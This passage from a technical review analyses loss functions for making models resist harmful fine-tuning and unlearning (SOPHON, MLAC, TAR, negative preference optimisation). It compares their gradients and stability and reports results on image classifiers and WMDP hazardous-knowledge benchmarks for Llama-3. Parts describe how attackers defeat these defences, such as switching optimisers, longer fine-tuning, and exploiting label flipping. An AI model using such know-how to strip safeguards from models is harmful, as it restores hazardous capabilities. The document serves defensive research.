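Deng and colleagues report five failed attempts to train a protected classifier with cross-entropy. In some, the loss became NaN, and in others it changed abruptly and diverged as it rose, and the resulting models performed poorly. They also report three failures with squared error on diffusion models. NaN appeared there too, and in one run the loss dropped suddenly to zero several times. They do not explain these drops, which are strange because the objective is supposed to increase the error.

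These runs show that ordinary losses can fail in this kind of training, through numerical errors and erratic loss values. We can't tell how often this happens, because Deng and colleagues present the runs as examples and don't say how many runs succeeded. They saw no instability in more than 200 uses of their replacement losses, which a later section describes. This contrast is good evidence that the choice of loss matters, but each replacement has both a minimum and a gradient that fades near it, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two properties.

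The cause of the failures is inferred. Deng and colleagues derive the gradient at the logits and plot the loss, but they do not plot the gradients or weights of the failed runs, or identify the calculation that first produced NaN. Growth through the layers, a lagging optimiser and numerical overflow could all have contributed, and SOPHON's experiments don't show which did. Garg and colleagues' measurements make growth through the layers plausible, but they come from unlearning in a language model, with no simulated attacker lowering the harmful loss between the defender's updates.

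Tamirisa and colleagues state that maximising cross-entropy can cause divergence in language models, but the run they plot doesn't show this because it used a clamped version of the loss. Their adapted version of MLAC did diverge, as a later section explains. Training does not always diverge within a practical number of steps. MLAC's long training run on BERT-tiny produced a working classifier, although the trained adversarial head and refitted outputs would have held the loss down.

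### When a retain loss can hold the objective in check

A defender also always minimises a retain loss on ordinary data. Whether this can stop the harmful loss from growing without bound depends on how much the ordinary and harmful data have in common.

Take the two extremes, using the two-class loss *C*(*m*) = log(1 + exp(−*m*)). If the same margin decides both the ordinary and the harmful task, the defender minimises

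*C*(*m*) − λ*C*(*m*) = (1 − λ)*C*(*m*)

When the ordinary and harmful tasks share a margin, the model does equally well on both if λ is below 1, and training ruins both if λ is above 1. If the tasks have separate margins, *m*₁ for the ordinary task and *m*₂ for the harmful one, the defender minimises *C*(*m*₁) − λ*C*(*m*₂). For any λ above zero, the model can then do the ordinary task perfectly while *m*₂ falls forever. The retain loss protects ordinary ability but has no effect on the growth of the harmful-task loss.

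Real data lie in between. Yin and colleagues estimated the overlap in TOFU by counting pairs of adjacent words, and found that 44% of the pairs in the forget set also appeared in the retain set. Overlap lets the retain loss partly limit the maximisation, because lowering a shared word's probability in harmful text tends to lower it in ordinary text too. But a large network can usually change its predictions on harmful text with little effect on the ordinary text in its training batches, and as long as it can, the combined objective has no minimum.

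The retain loss can't be relied on to outweigh the negative cross-entropy term either, because its gradient at the logits has the same limit of √2 per token. Yin and colleagues note that the two gradients can balance at an arbitrarily small probability for the harmful token, unless the retain gradient is stronger below some probability. They assume this condition without deriving it.

In their tests, the assumption held for one model and failed for another. They combined gradient ascent on the data to forget with ordinary training on the data to retain. The Llama model with one billion weights kept a general ability score of 0.47 out of 1 under this combination, while gradient ascent alone reduced the score to zero. The model with eight billion weights, trained with the same combination, scored 0.09 or less on questions about real authors and world facts.

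Zhang and colleagues also found that a retain loss could fail to prevent collapse. On a small artificial classification problem, they chose learning rates that kept training stable for 2,000 steps, but predictions on the retain data still drifted increasingly far from those of a model that had never seen the data to forget. On TOFU, with 1% of the authors to forget, unlearning was at its best after six steps and then quickly got worse, with or without a retain loss. The best stopping point varied from case to case with no clear pattern, which makes early stopping hard to use as a remedy. *UNO* (2025) reports similar damage in a generator of handwritten digits after 49 updates to remove the digit 1, whether gradient ascent was used alone or alternated with training on the other digits.

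In tamper-resistance training, the retain loss depends only on the released weights. If the attacked model's predictions become absurd, the retain loss increases only to the extent that the released model gets worse too. It may therefore protect the released model well without stopping the harmful loss after an attack from growing.

SOPHON's training runs failed even though, by default, every update against fine-tuning was followed by one on ordinary data. Adam may have made the ordinary-data updates less effective, because its steps stay about the same length when the loss on that data rises sharply, whereas plain gradient descent can take longer steps to correct it.

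## How the loss spikes early in fine-tuning and then recovers

Training with negative cross-entropy can stay stable and still produce a model that resists only the beginning of an attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues used this loss in TAR, their model learned to "explode the adversary's loss for the first few inner loop steps", while the loss at later steps stayed low. Such a defence barely hinders an attacker who trains past those first steps. When they used negative entropy instead, the defence eventually affected every step of the simulated attack.

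### The two training runs

The evidence is a two-panel figure that compares negative cross-entropy with negative entropy. Each panel shows the 64-step simulated attack at three points during 750 outer steps of TAR training on hazardous knowledge. With negative cross-entropy, the attacked model's loss starts high and quickly falls, and more outer training does not raise the rest of the curve. With negative entropy, the curve is high and level across all 64 steps by the end of training.

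Tamirisa and colleagues write in the main text that the loss spikes during the first few steps of the attack, but in an appendix they write that it spikes only in the first step. The difference may come from how they made the figure. TAR can skip checkpoints, and they smoothed the plotted curves, so a single high value could look like several. Either way, the spike covers a small part of the attack.

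The cross-entropy in this run was already clamped at a maximum value, so a spike above that maximum did not improve the tamper-resistance loss any further. Tamirisa and colleagues set the maximum at 11.76, the loss of a model that guesses uniformly, in their adapted version of MLAC, and the plotted run probably used the same value.

The panels also plot different quantities, cross-entropy on one side and entropy on the other, and high entropy does not guarantee high cross-entropy. Suppose a model with Llama-3's vocabulary gives the right token a probability of 2% and spreads the rest evenly. Its entropy is 11.62, almost the maximum, but its cross-entropy is only 3.91. This is less of a worry because when Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the entropy-trained model for 1,000 steps in a separate test, its cross-entropy never fell below 7.

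Neither panel shows what the attacked models could do. Text about biology consists largely of ordinary words, so an attacked model can lower its loss by predicting those words better, without regaining much hazardous knowledge. In *A Few Steps Further*, a study of defences against harmful fine-tuning, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out that a fall in harmful loss does not establish that the attacker has succeeded, because the attack may also have reduced the model's general ability.

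The closest measurements of ability are for the adapted MLAC, which also used clamped negative cross-entropy. After attack, it averaged 50.6% on the biosecurity questions, compared with 35.2% for TAR and 70.5% for the undefended model. If the plotted run behaved similarly, its model was clearly less resistant than TAR but still had some resistance that the loss curve does not show.

### What an average over checkpoints allows

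MLAC and TAR both average the loss over the checkpoints of an attack, with equal weight on each. The table shows an example with four checkpoints. The last row shows a model that guesses uniformly at every checkpoint.

| Loss at each checkpoint | Average | Average with each loss capped at 11.76 | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40, 1, 1, 1 | 10.75 | 3.69 | 1 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
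| 11.76 at all four | 11.76 | 11.76 | 11.76 |

Without a cap, the spiked attack in the second row has a higher average loss than the flat one in the third, even though it ends with a loss of 1. An attacker can stop at any checkpoint, so the lowest loss along the way is a better measure of the defence than the average. The lowest loss is 1 for the spiked attack and 8 for the flat one.

A spike has to be higher when there are more checkpoints to offset. Taking every fourth step of a 64-step attack gives 16 checkpoints. If 15 of them have a loss of 1, the other needs a loss of 113 for the average to match a constant loss of 8. Cross-entropy has no upper bound and can get this high. In the previous section's gradient ascent experiments, it rose into the hundreds.

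The cap reverses the ranking. With four checkpoints, the spiked attack averages 3.69, which is lower than the flat one. With 16, a single capped spike raises the average to only 1.67, and the model would need to reach the cap at 11 checkpoints to average more than a flat 8. The run that Tamirisa and colleagues plotted had a cap and still produced a spike, so unbounded reward cannot be the whole explanation.

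The negative entropy run makes the result more puzzling. A model that guesses uniformly throughout an attack gets the best possible score from the capped loss, and the entropy-trained model came close to this, keeping its cross-entropy at 7 or more in testing. So training with the capped loss failed to find a solution that scores better on that loss, even though TAR could reach it with a different one. The retain loss may partly explain this, if a flat curve reduces ordinary ability more than a spike does. Training could also have reached a spike first and then got stuck, since a spike still scores better than no defence, by 3.69 to 1 in the table.

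### Why training might get stuck at a spike

Tamirisa and colleagues report the spike without explaining it, and their experiments do not isolate a cause. The explanations below are inferences from how the losses and the training method work.

#### Weak gradients after recovery

As the attacker recovers the harmful knowledge, the model predicts more tokens well. Cross-entropy has its weakest gradient on those tokens, so later checkpoints may contribute little to the defender's update. The gradient of entropy also shrinks as the model becomes confident, but more slowly. For a prediction with two outcomes, where *p* is the probability of the right one and *z* is its logit, the gradients are

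∂(cross-entropy)/∂*z* = −(1 − *p*)

∂(entropy)/∂*z* = −*p*(1 − *p*) log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The defender wants to raise both quantities, so a negative value means that the update lowers the logit of the right outcome.

| Probability of the right outcome | Gradient of cross-entropy | Gradient of entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | −0.001 | −0.007 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.045 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0 |
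| 0.01 | −0.99 | +0.045 |

At a probability of 0.99, entropy's gradient is about four and a half times as large as cross-entropy's. The gap can be wider for a language model. If the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the rest of Llama-3's vocabulary, entropy's gradient is about 0.16, which is about 16 times as large as cross-entropy's.

As the last row shows, cross-entropy pushes hardest where the right outcome is already unlikely, so one early checkpoint full of wrong answers can outweigh dozens of later ones where the attacker has recovered. Entropy instead pushes back towards an even split there, so it doesn't reward the model for becoming confidently wrong at the start.

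A cap removes part of this imbalance, because the early checkpoint's loss is above the cap and contributes no gradient. But the later checkpoints' gradients are still weak, and they compete with the gradient of the retain loss. TAR's outer loop uses a form of Adam, which enlarges small gradients, but it rescales only the sum of these gradients, so it cannot restore the balance between them.

One weakness of this explanation is that an attacked language model does not give most correct tokens a probability of 0.99. If its average loss is 2, the typical probability (the geometric mean) is about 0.14, where the gradient of cross-entropy is still 0.86. Weak gradients would matter mainly if the hazardous knowledge lay in the tokens that the attacked model predicts confidently.

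*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect support. Its method trains an attacked copy alongside the main model. After each step of the copy, it computes the defender's gradient on the copy, divides that gradient by its length, and applies it to the main model. The update therefore starts out as large at a checkpoint where the attacker has recovered as at one where the loss is enormous. A further rule then discards the parts of the update that would harm ordinary ability.

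They added the division because gradients shrank late in training. In a test on a model with 14 million weights, it raised the post-relearning loss on Python code from 4.80 to 8.51. Gradient size mattered there, but they describe gradients shrinking over the course of defensive training, and this explanation requires them to shrink during each attack. The division also did not help in every setting.

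#### Updates that the attack erases

The first-order approximation may be less accurate at later checkpoints. Suppose each of an attacker's steps closes a tenth of the distance to some target weights. If the defender moves the starting weights by one unit, the first checkpoint moves by 0.9, the sixteenth by 0.19, and the sixty-fourth by about 0.001. Under the approximation, all of them would move by the full unit.

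For example, the defender might find a change that would raise the loss at step 64 and apply it to the starting weights. The attacker would undo nearly all of that change by step 64, but much of it would remain during the first few steps. Updates meant for the end of the attack would then add to the spike at the beginning. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives an upper bound on the relative error of the first-order gradient. The bound grows with the number of attack steps, although the actual error could be well below it.

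The approximation cannot be the only cause, because TAR also used it with negative entropy and got a flat curve. If it contributes, it must do so in combination with something specific to cross-entropy. MLAC's original experiment is consistent with the approximation playing a role, because MLAC used the negated loss with the full gradient and its protection lasted through real attacks of up to 1,000 steps. But its model was tiny, its task had two labels, and the simulated attacker could refit its outputs, so any of these differences might have prevented a spike.

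#### Wrong answers that are easy to remove

A language model can reach a high cross-entropy on harmful text, without losing any knowledge, by always predicting a junk token that never appears in that text. Suppose there are four possible tokens. The right one has a logit of 5, two others have 0, and the junk token has 45 at every position, so the cross-entropy is 40. Once an attacker brings the junk token's logit down to 0, the right token has a probability of 0.98 and the cross-entropy is 0.02.

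Fine-tuning can make this correction quickly because the junk token is wrong at every position, so the gradients from all positions lower its logit. The right token changes from one position to the next, so the gradients that would raise different right tokens partly cancel out. A negative entropy loss would not favour the junk token, because a model that confidently predicts one token has an entropy close to zero.

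Sondej and colleagues describe a similar tendency in unlearning, where training with cross-entropy sometimes raises other logits that are already high instead of lowering the correct token's logit. They tried a loss that ignores the softmax and lowers the correct token's logit relative to the average logit. This loss sometimes beat both cross-entropy and entropy, but not reliably across datasets.

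They also suspect that ordinary unlearning only makes harmful circuits dormant. A dormant circuit has little effect on the output, so backpropagation cannot locate it, and simulated fine-tuning helps by reactivating it. If they are right, the first checkpoints of an attack are the least useful place to compute the defender's gradient, because the circuits are still largely dormant. But negative cross-entropy gives those checkpoints the most weight whenever their losses are high and below any cap.

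These explanations are compatible. Predicting a junk token would produce the spike, and weak gradients and misdirected updates would then keep training from raising the loss at later steps. To help separate these causes, a defender could give each checkpoint's gradient the same length, compute full gradients on a small model, or check which tokens the model predicts during the spike.

### A flat curve and a high starting point

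Tamirisa and colleagues say they aim to keep the attacker's loss flat at a high value "rather than simply raise its y-intercept", which is the loss before the attacker's first step. Raising the starting loss does little to delay the attacker in the earlier example, who closes a tenth of the distance to the target weights at each step. If the loss is proportional to the square of that distance, each step reduces it by 19%, and a loss of 40 falls below 1 after 18 steps. Doubling the starting loss to 80 delays this only until step 21. Halving the share of the distance that each step closes, with the loss still starting at 40, delays it until step 36.

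The test in which TAR's loss stayed above 7 also included a model trained with LLMU, an unlearning method that raises the loss on harmful text without simulating an attack. Within 20 steps, that model's loss had fallen into the range where its score on the WMDP questions recovers. In hundreds of small experiments, Sondej and colleagues also found that almost every method they tried could raise the loss on the unwanted data, but relearning usually brought it straight back down.

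Glarou and Jaggi (2026) make a clearer comparison in *DETER*. They trained small language models from scratch, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. They removed the documents most related to medicine from the training data, then took one gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps. They tried both sharing the optimiser's running averages of past gradients between the two kinds of step and keeping them separate.

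The table shows how much higher the loss on medical papers was before the attack than for a model trained on all the data. It also shows how much medical text an attacker needed to bring the loss down to that model's level, as a multiple of the amount needed when the documents had only been removed.

| Model size and optimiser | Running averages | Increase in medical loss before attack | Medical text needed |
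|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights, Muon | Separate | 0.47 | 1.66× |
| 113 million weights, Muon | Shared | 10.99 | 1.62× |
| 113 million weights, AdamW | Separate | 0.75 | 1.93× |
| 113 million weights, AdamW | Shared | 13.83 | 1.79× |
| 224 million weights, AdamW | Separate | 8.11 | 3.35× |
| 224 million weights, AdamW | Shared | 25.23 | 2.47× |

In all three pairs, sharing the averages produced a much higher starting loss and slightly or clearly less resistance. Nearly all of the additional loss disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps. Each model was fine-tuned only once, so the small differences may be noise. But sharing the averages raised the starting loss by more than 10 in every pair, which should have increased resistance noticeably if starting loss mattered much. Both versions used the same objective and reached similar losses on general text, so this is good evidence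 that starting loss is a poor guide to resistance. The comparison did not include a simulated attacker, however, so it does not explain the spike in TAR.

A loss curve that stays flat for 64 simulated steps may still drop later, so longer attacks are needed to test whether it does. Zloczower and colleagues illustrate one possible mechanism. A defence might place the released model on a nearly level stretch of the harmful loss, where an attacker makes little progress at first. With more training, the attacker reaches a steeper region and the loss falls.

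### How the two losses compare in other methods

Negative cross-entropy sometimes does better than negative entropy. Sondej and colleagues tried both in MUDMAN, on models with 14 million to one billion weights. Negative cross-entropy worked best when they measured the loss on Python code or biology text after relearning, while negative entropy worked best when they measured accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions.

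The choice of measure may have influenced this result. Negative cross-entropy did better when the score was a cross-entropy and worse when the score was the share of questions answered correctly, which is closer to what a defender cares about. MUDMAN also differs from TAR in ways that could suppress a spike. It does not average the loss over a whole attack before updating the model, and it scales every gradient to the same length before removing the harmful parts.

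Glarou and Jaggi's results favour cross-entropy even more. On their model with 113 million weights, they compared gradient ascent with six other objectives, including maximum entropy and a version of gradient ascent that stops once a token's probability falls below that of a uniform guess. Plain gradient ascent gave the best trade-off between resistance and loss on general text. They suggest that it works because it lowers the probability of medical text without specifying what the model should predict instead, while ordinary pretraining continues to improve predictions on other text.

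In the largest model, which had about one billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to undo the suppression, compared with 0.10 million when the documents had only been removed. The medical loss also fell gradually during fine-tuning, without the sudden early drop that occurred after ordinary unlearning. However, 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

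Pretraining avoids several of the conditions that may produce a spike in TAR. Glarou and Jaggi's method has no simulated attack, so it does not average over checkpoints or apply gradients from attacked weights to the starting weights. Frequent training on ordinary text also gives the model many chances to recover from a harmful update. TAR's comparison is still more relevant to a defender who starts from a finished model and trains it for 750 outer steps, because that defender has none of these advantages.

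## Capped and inverted losses on the harmful data

A defender can still aim to make the right harmful answer unlikely, as negative cross-entropy does, but change how hard the loss pushes and where it stops. The table lists the main ways to do this for models that output probabilities. In the table, *p* is the probability of the right answer, *V* is the vocabulary size and *C* is the number of classes. The push is how strongly the loss drives down the right answer's logit.

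| Loss to minimise | Formula | Push | Where the push vanishes | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative cross-entropy | log *p* | 1 − *p* | *p* near 1 | Yes |
| Clamped negative cross-entropy | −min(−log *p*, log *V*) | 1 − *p*, then 0 | *p* near 1, and *p* below 1/*V* | Yes |
| Inverse cross-entropy | −log(1 − *p*) | *p* | *p* near 0 | Yes |
| Min Posterior | −log(1 − *p*), ignored below a threshold | *p*, then 0 | *p* below 1/*V* | Yes |
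| Divergence from uniform | −(1/*C*) Σⱼ log(*C pⱼ*) | *p* − 1/*C* | All answers equally likely | No |
| Negative preference optimisation | (2/β) log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β) | *w*(1 − *p*) | *p* near 1 and *p* near 0 | Yes |
| Negative log of cross-entropy | −log(−log *p*) | (1 − *p*)/(−log *p*) | *p* near 0, very slowly | Yes |

The symbols *p*₀, β and *w* are explained below. The need for labels matters mainly for images, which someone has to annotate. For a language model, the label is the next token of the harmful text.

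### Clamping at the loss of a uniform guess

Clamping leaves cross-entropy unchanged up to a maximum and gives no reward for exceeding it. Tamirisa and colleagues set the maximum at log *V* (11.76 for Llama-3), the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary, so the defender gains nothing by making the model worse than that.

Capping the loss gives it a minimum, but the gradient doesn't shrink as the model approaches the cap. The gradient on the right token's logit has a magnitude of 0.99999 just before that token's probability falls to 1/128,256, and zero just after. If a large step carries the model well past the cap, there is no gradient to bring it back. The loss that Feutry and colleagues used for private representations does correct such an overshoot, because it lowers the adversary's loss again once it exceeds that of a random guess.

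The cap's effect also depends on whether it applies to each token or to the average over a batch. The average loss can reach 11.76 if half the tokens have a loss of 23.52 and the model predicts the other half perfectly. A cap on the average would give this batch the maximum score, but a cap on each token would give it only half the maximum and remove the gradient from the tokens above the cap.

### Inverse cross-entropy

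Deng and colleagues designed inverse cross-entropy for SOPHON, their method for protecting image models. It replaces log *p* with −log(1 − *p*). Both fall as the right answer becomes less likely, but inverse cross-entropy can't go below zero, and its gradient is

∂(inverse cross-entropy)/∂*zᵢ* = *p* for the right answer, and −*p* · *pᵢ*/(1 − *p*) for each wrong one

Training lowers the right answer's logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Both effects fade as *p* approaches zero.

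The next table compares the push for a ten-class classifier whose wrong answers share the remaining probability equally. The cap is log 10, the loss of a uniform guess. A negative number means training raises the right answer's logit.

| Probability of the right answer | Negative cross-entropy | Clamped | Inverse cross-entropy | Divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
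| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.001 | −0.099 |

Inverse cross-entropy has its largest gradients where the attacker has succeeded, unlike negative cross-entropy, whose gradients are largest where the model is already wrong. In a simulated attack, inverse cross-entropy should therefore focus the defender's training on the checkpoints where the model has recovered. It should also remove the reward for an early loss spike, because raising a checkpoint's cross-entropy from 10 to 40 reduces inverse cross-entropy by less than 0.0001.

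Inverse cross-entropy, −log(1 − *p*), still rewards flipping labels. With two classes, 1 − *p* is the probability of the wrong label, so minimising the loss is the same as ordinary training with every label reversed. With more classes, the incentive is smaller. A ten-class model that guesses uniformly has a loss of −log 0.9, or 0.105, while one that identifies the right answer and gives it zero probability has a loss of zero. With Llama-3's vocabulary, the difference is only 0.000008.

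### Divergence from the uniform distribution

SOPHON's other loss for classifiers removes this incentive by giving the model a specific target, the uniform distribution. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between that target and the model's prediction. Its gradient for each class is *pᵢ* − 1/*C*, the same as the gradient of cross-entropy with the label replaced by an equal share for each class.

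The loss strongly pushes down the right answer's probability when the model is confident in that answer, and pushes it back up when the probability falls below chance. It penalises confident wrong answers as heavily as confident right ones, so flipping labels doesn't reduce the loss. Maximising entropy, covered in the next section, has the same target but a different gradient.

Because divergence from uniform ignores labels, it suppresses every classification task on the chosen images. In Deng and colleagues' example of face photographs, inverse cross-entropy with race labels targets racial classification and can leave the model able to identify gender, but divergence from uniform would suppress both. Suppressing every task is useful to a defender who can't list every misuse in advance, but a drawback for one who wants to keep some uses of the same images.

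### The denial-of-service loss

A diffusion model predicts noise values instead of probabilities, so SOPHON needs a different loss for image generators. Its denial-of-service loss is the squared norm of the model's prediction, ‖ε̂‖², which has a gradient of 2ε̂ᵢ for each predicted value. Minimizing it pulls every prediction towards zero, where the gradient vanishes. The defender needs images from the restricted domain but no labels, and the loss doesn't use the true noise.

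The noise has a variance of 1, so a model that always predicts zero has an average squared error of about 1. Negated squared error would reward an error of a million, whereas under this loss the model only has to remove no noise. Deng and colleagues got very close to that with a generator they protected against being fine-tuned to produce faces. Its error on faces was 0.990 before any attack.

After 20 epochs (passes through the data) of fine-tuning, the protected model's error on faces had fallen to 0.705. A model trained from scratch reached 0.479 in the same time, and the original model was at 0.477 before fine-tuning. The protected model's error on its original images rose only slightly, from 0.478 to 0.500. Its error on faces was still falling when the test ended, so the protection may only have delayed the attacker.

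### How SOPHON trains a protected model

SOPHON alternates between suppressing the restricted task and practising the original one. With the default settings, it repeats these steps 800 times:

1. Choose a learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² and a batch size between 50 and 250 for each simulated attack. An attack may start from the whole model or from a version with a randomly reset last layer.
2. Fine-tune a copy for 50 steps with Adam.
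3. After every step, compute one of the suppression losses on separate restricted data, and add up the results with chosen weights.
4. Apply the gradient of this sum to the original weights, using the first-order approximation and a learning rate of 0.0003.
5. Make one ordinary training update on the original task, with a learning rate of 0.0005.

Deng and colleagues tested this mainly on CAFormer, an image classifier with 53.9 million weights. They trained it on ImageNette, which has ten easily distinguished kinds of object, and tried to prevent fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. The defender used half of the CIFAR-10 training images and the attacker used the other half. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs (5,000 updates).

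| Starting model | Fine-tune everything | Reset last layer, fine-tune everything | Reset last layer, train only that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8% | 85.1% | 44.5% |
| SOPHON | 15.2% | 13.3% | 10.4% |

An attacker using this fine-tuning recipe would have done better to train a model from scratch, which gave 62.7% accuracy. The protected model's accuracy on ImageNette fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%. SOPHON gave similar results on four other image datasets and with four other network architectures, where the highest accuracy after an attack was 19.6%.

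That 19.6% came from SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, and stayed the same from the first epoch to the twentieth. It matches the share of 1s in the SVHN test set. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, accuracy stayed at 11.3% for 15 epochs, which is also the share of 1s. The protected models were probably giving the same answer for every image.

#### The attacker's optimiser

The attacks in the table used gradient descent with momentum, which takes tiny steps when gradients are tiny. Attacks that used Adam and similar optimisers, which rescale their steps, did far better.

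| Attacker's optimiser | SOPHON, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 50 epochs | From scratch, 20 epochs | Original, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 10.6% | Not tested | 62.2% | 85.0% |
| Adagrad | 22.2% | 49.8% | 64.2% | 84.6% |
| Adadelta | 56.4% | 78.8% | 64.4% | 87.3% |
| Adam | 50.2% | 75.6% | 63.5% | 89.9% |

With Adam and Adadelta, the protected model ended 12 and 14 percentage points above a model trained from scratch for 20 epochs. By Henderson and colleagues' standard, these attackers gained something from downloading it. Deng and colleagues estimate that this took about ten times the effort of training from scratch, so SOPHON did make the attack harder. The Adagrad average comes from five runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 points.

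Adam worked surprisingly well for the attacker, given that every simulated attack used it. But those attacks lasted 50 steps and the real ones lasted thousands. SOPHON may have moved the model to a region where the attacker's gradients are very small. An optimiser that rescales gradients can eventually leave such a region, while momentum at a low learning rate stays there.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the same kind of weakness more widely in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*. They tested four defences on image generation and classification, changing the attacker's data, fine-tuning method or starting weights one at a time. In many cases, the protected model relearned the harmful task nearly as well as an unprotected one.

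#### Accuracies below chance

In SOPHON's tests of different learning rates, some attacked models scored far below the 10% expected from guessing. With a learning rate of 0.00001, accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images was 1.4% after one epoch and 0.9% after twenty. To be wrong so consistently, the model must have used information about the right answers.

Deng and colleagues count these results as successful resistance, but they look more like the label flipping that Henderson and colleagues warned about. Inverse cross-entropy rewards such results, while a divergence-from-uniform loss would penalise them, but the paper does not specify which loss produced these models. The same rows list an accuracy of 10.0% before fine-tuning, and it is unclear how one epoch at such a low learning rate could have changed so many answers.

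If the class that the model ranks last is usually the right one, an attacker could recover much of the accuracy without fine-tuning by choosing that class. The main experiment provides some evidence against such simple flipping, because training a new last layer would have exposed it but reached only 10.4% accuracy. However, that attack used momentum, and even the original model reached only 44.5% under the same attack.

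### The same losses in a language model

Tamirisa and colleagues adapted three of these losses to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One was Min Posterior, a baseline they designed themselves. For each token of harmful text, its loss is

−log(1 − *p* + ε) if log *p* ≥ −log *V*, and 0 otherwise

The constant ε, set to 10⁻¹², avoids taking the logarithm of zero when *p* rounds to 1. Apart from ε, Min Posterior is inverse cross-entropy with a cut-off at the probability of a uniform guess. The cut-off changes very little, because the push there is already only 0.000008. Min Posterior trains directly on the harmful text, without a simulated attack, while also minimising ordinary cross-entropy on retain data.

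The others were versions of MLAC and SOPHON with simulated attacks. MLAC with plain negative cross-entropy diverged under various settings, so Tamirisa and colleagues clamped its loss at 11.76. For SOPHON, they used inverse cross-entropy and alternated between suppression and ordinary updates, as the original does.

Each cell gives percentages for biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, in that order. General ability is the MMLU score excluding related subjects. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

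| Defence | General ability before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3, 68.2, 68.2 | 70.5, 47.8, 46.4 | 70.5, 47.8, 46.4 |
| Min Posterior | 65.6, 66.8, 66.6 | 50.4, 49.5, 41.8 | 66.0, 47.5, 41.9 |
| MLAC, clamped | 49.1, 47.8, 36.0 | 31.2, 29.9, 26.6 | 50.6, 33.6, 35.1 |
| SOPHON | 27.2, 23.3, 24.4 | 24.0, 26.2, 24.6 | 28.3, 26.1, 30.4 |

SOPHON has the lowest WMDP scores after attack, but they aren't evidence of tamper resistance, because the model had lost nearly all its general knowledge before the attack. Clamped MLAC did resist tampering on chemistry, where it removed about 62% of the advantage over guessing. That version lost about 20 points of general ability, and the cybersecurity version lost 32. TAR, which uses an entropy loss, kept more general ability than clamped MLAC in all three subjects and had lower WMDP scores after attack.

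Min Posterior kept general ability almost intact but barely suppressed the hazardous knowledge, even before an attack. Its pre-attack biosecurity score was 50.4%, compared with 29.9% for LLMU, which raises the loss on harmful text. This may be because inverse cross-entropy pushes mostly on tokens the model already predicts well. Suppose a passage has 90 predictable tokens, such as common words and word endings, each with a probability of 0.95, and 10 tokens that carry the hazardous facts, each with a probability of 0.2. Inverse cross-entropy puts 98% of its push on the predictable tokens, while negative cross-entropy puts 36% there. The retain loss then restores the model's predictions of those tokens, so little changes overall.

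#### Why SOPHON failed on text

Inverse cross-entropy was stable in SOPHON's image classifiers but failed here. It is unlikely that the formula alone caused the failure, because Min Posterior used nearly the same loss on the same language model and general ability fell by less than two points.

One difference is that the defender measures the loss after a simulated attack. The gradient of inverse cross-entropy normally shrinks as soon as the model stops predicting the harmful text well, but the attacker raises those probabilities again, so the gradient can stay large at every outer step. It shrinks only if the defence begins to work, as it did with the image classifiers, which could satisfy the loss by giving one constant or uniform answer to all restricted images. In biology text, an attacker quickly restores the probabilities of common words, and each defensive update is then aimed at making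 those words harder to predict.

Harmful text overlaps with ordinary text, which makes this more damaging. Sentences about pathogens consist mostly of ordinary words, whereas a classifier can usually distinguish a CIFAR-10 image from an ImageNette image and process them differently.

SOPHON's alternating updates may also have contributed. TAR combines the suppression and retain gradients in a single update, so the suppression gradient has less influence as it shrinks. SOPHON gives suppression its own Adam update, and Adam partly compensates for a shrinking gradient by rescaling the step. This would weaken the fading effect that inverse cross-entropy was designed to produce. SOPHON's original recipe also lacks TAR's penalty on drifting activations.

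These explanations are inferences, because Tamirisa and colleagues report that heavy tuning did not help but did not vary these features separately. The language model also had about 150 times as many weights as CAFormer and 128,256 possible outputs instead of ten. Deng and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether their results would apply to other domains, including language. One adaptation by another team is weak evidence that inverse cross-entropy can't work on text. A more informative test would replace the entropy loss in TAR's training loop with inverse cross-entropy and change nothing else.

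### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues slow gradient ascent down by comparing the model with its original version. Their loss, negative preference optimisation, comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way to train language models on pairs of better and worse answers. They kept only the worse answer of each pair, which in unlearning is the text to forget:

(2/β) log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β)

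Here *p* is the probability that the current model gives to the whole answer, *p*₀ is the original model's probability for it, and β is a positive constant. The loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of negative cross-entropy multiplied by

*w* = 2*p*^β / (*p*^β + *p*₀^β)

This weight is 1 at the start, when *p* equals *p*₀, and falls towards zero as the answer becomes less likely. A small β makes the weight fall slowly, and as β approaches zero the method turns into gradient ascent.

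The table shows roughly how many training steps each loss needs to raise the cross-entropy on a single answer. As in the earlier calculations, each step moves the answer's margin by a tenth of the push. We assume the original model gave the right answer a probability close to 1.

| Loss to minimise | From 5 to 20 | From 20 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative cross-entropy | 150 | 800 |
| Negative preference optimisation, β = 0.1 | 360 | 1.1 million |
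| Negative log of cross-entropy | 1,900 | 48,000 |
| Inverse cross-entropy | 5 billion | More than 10⁴⁴ |

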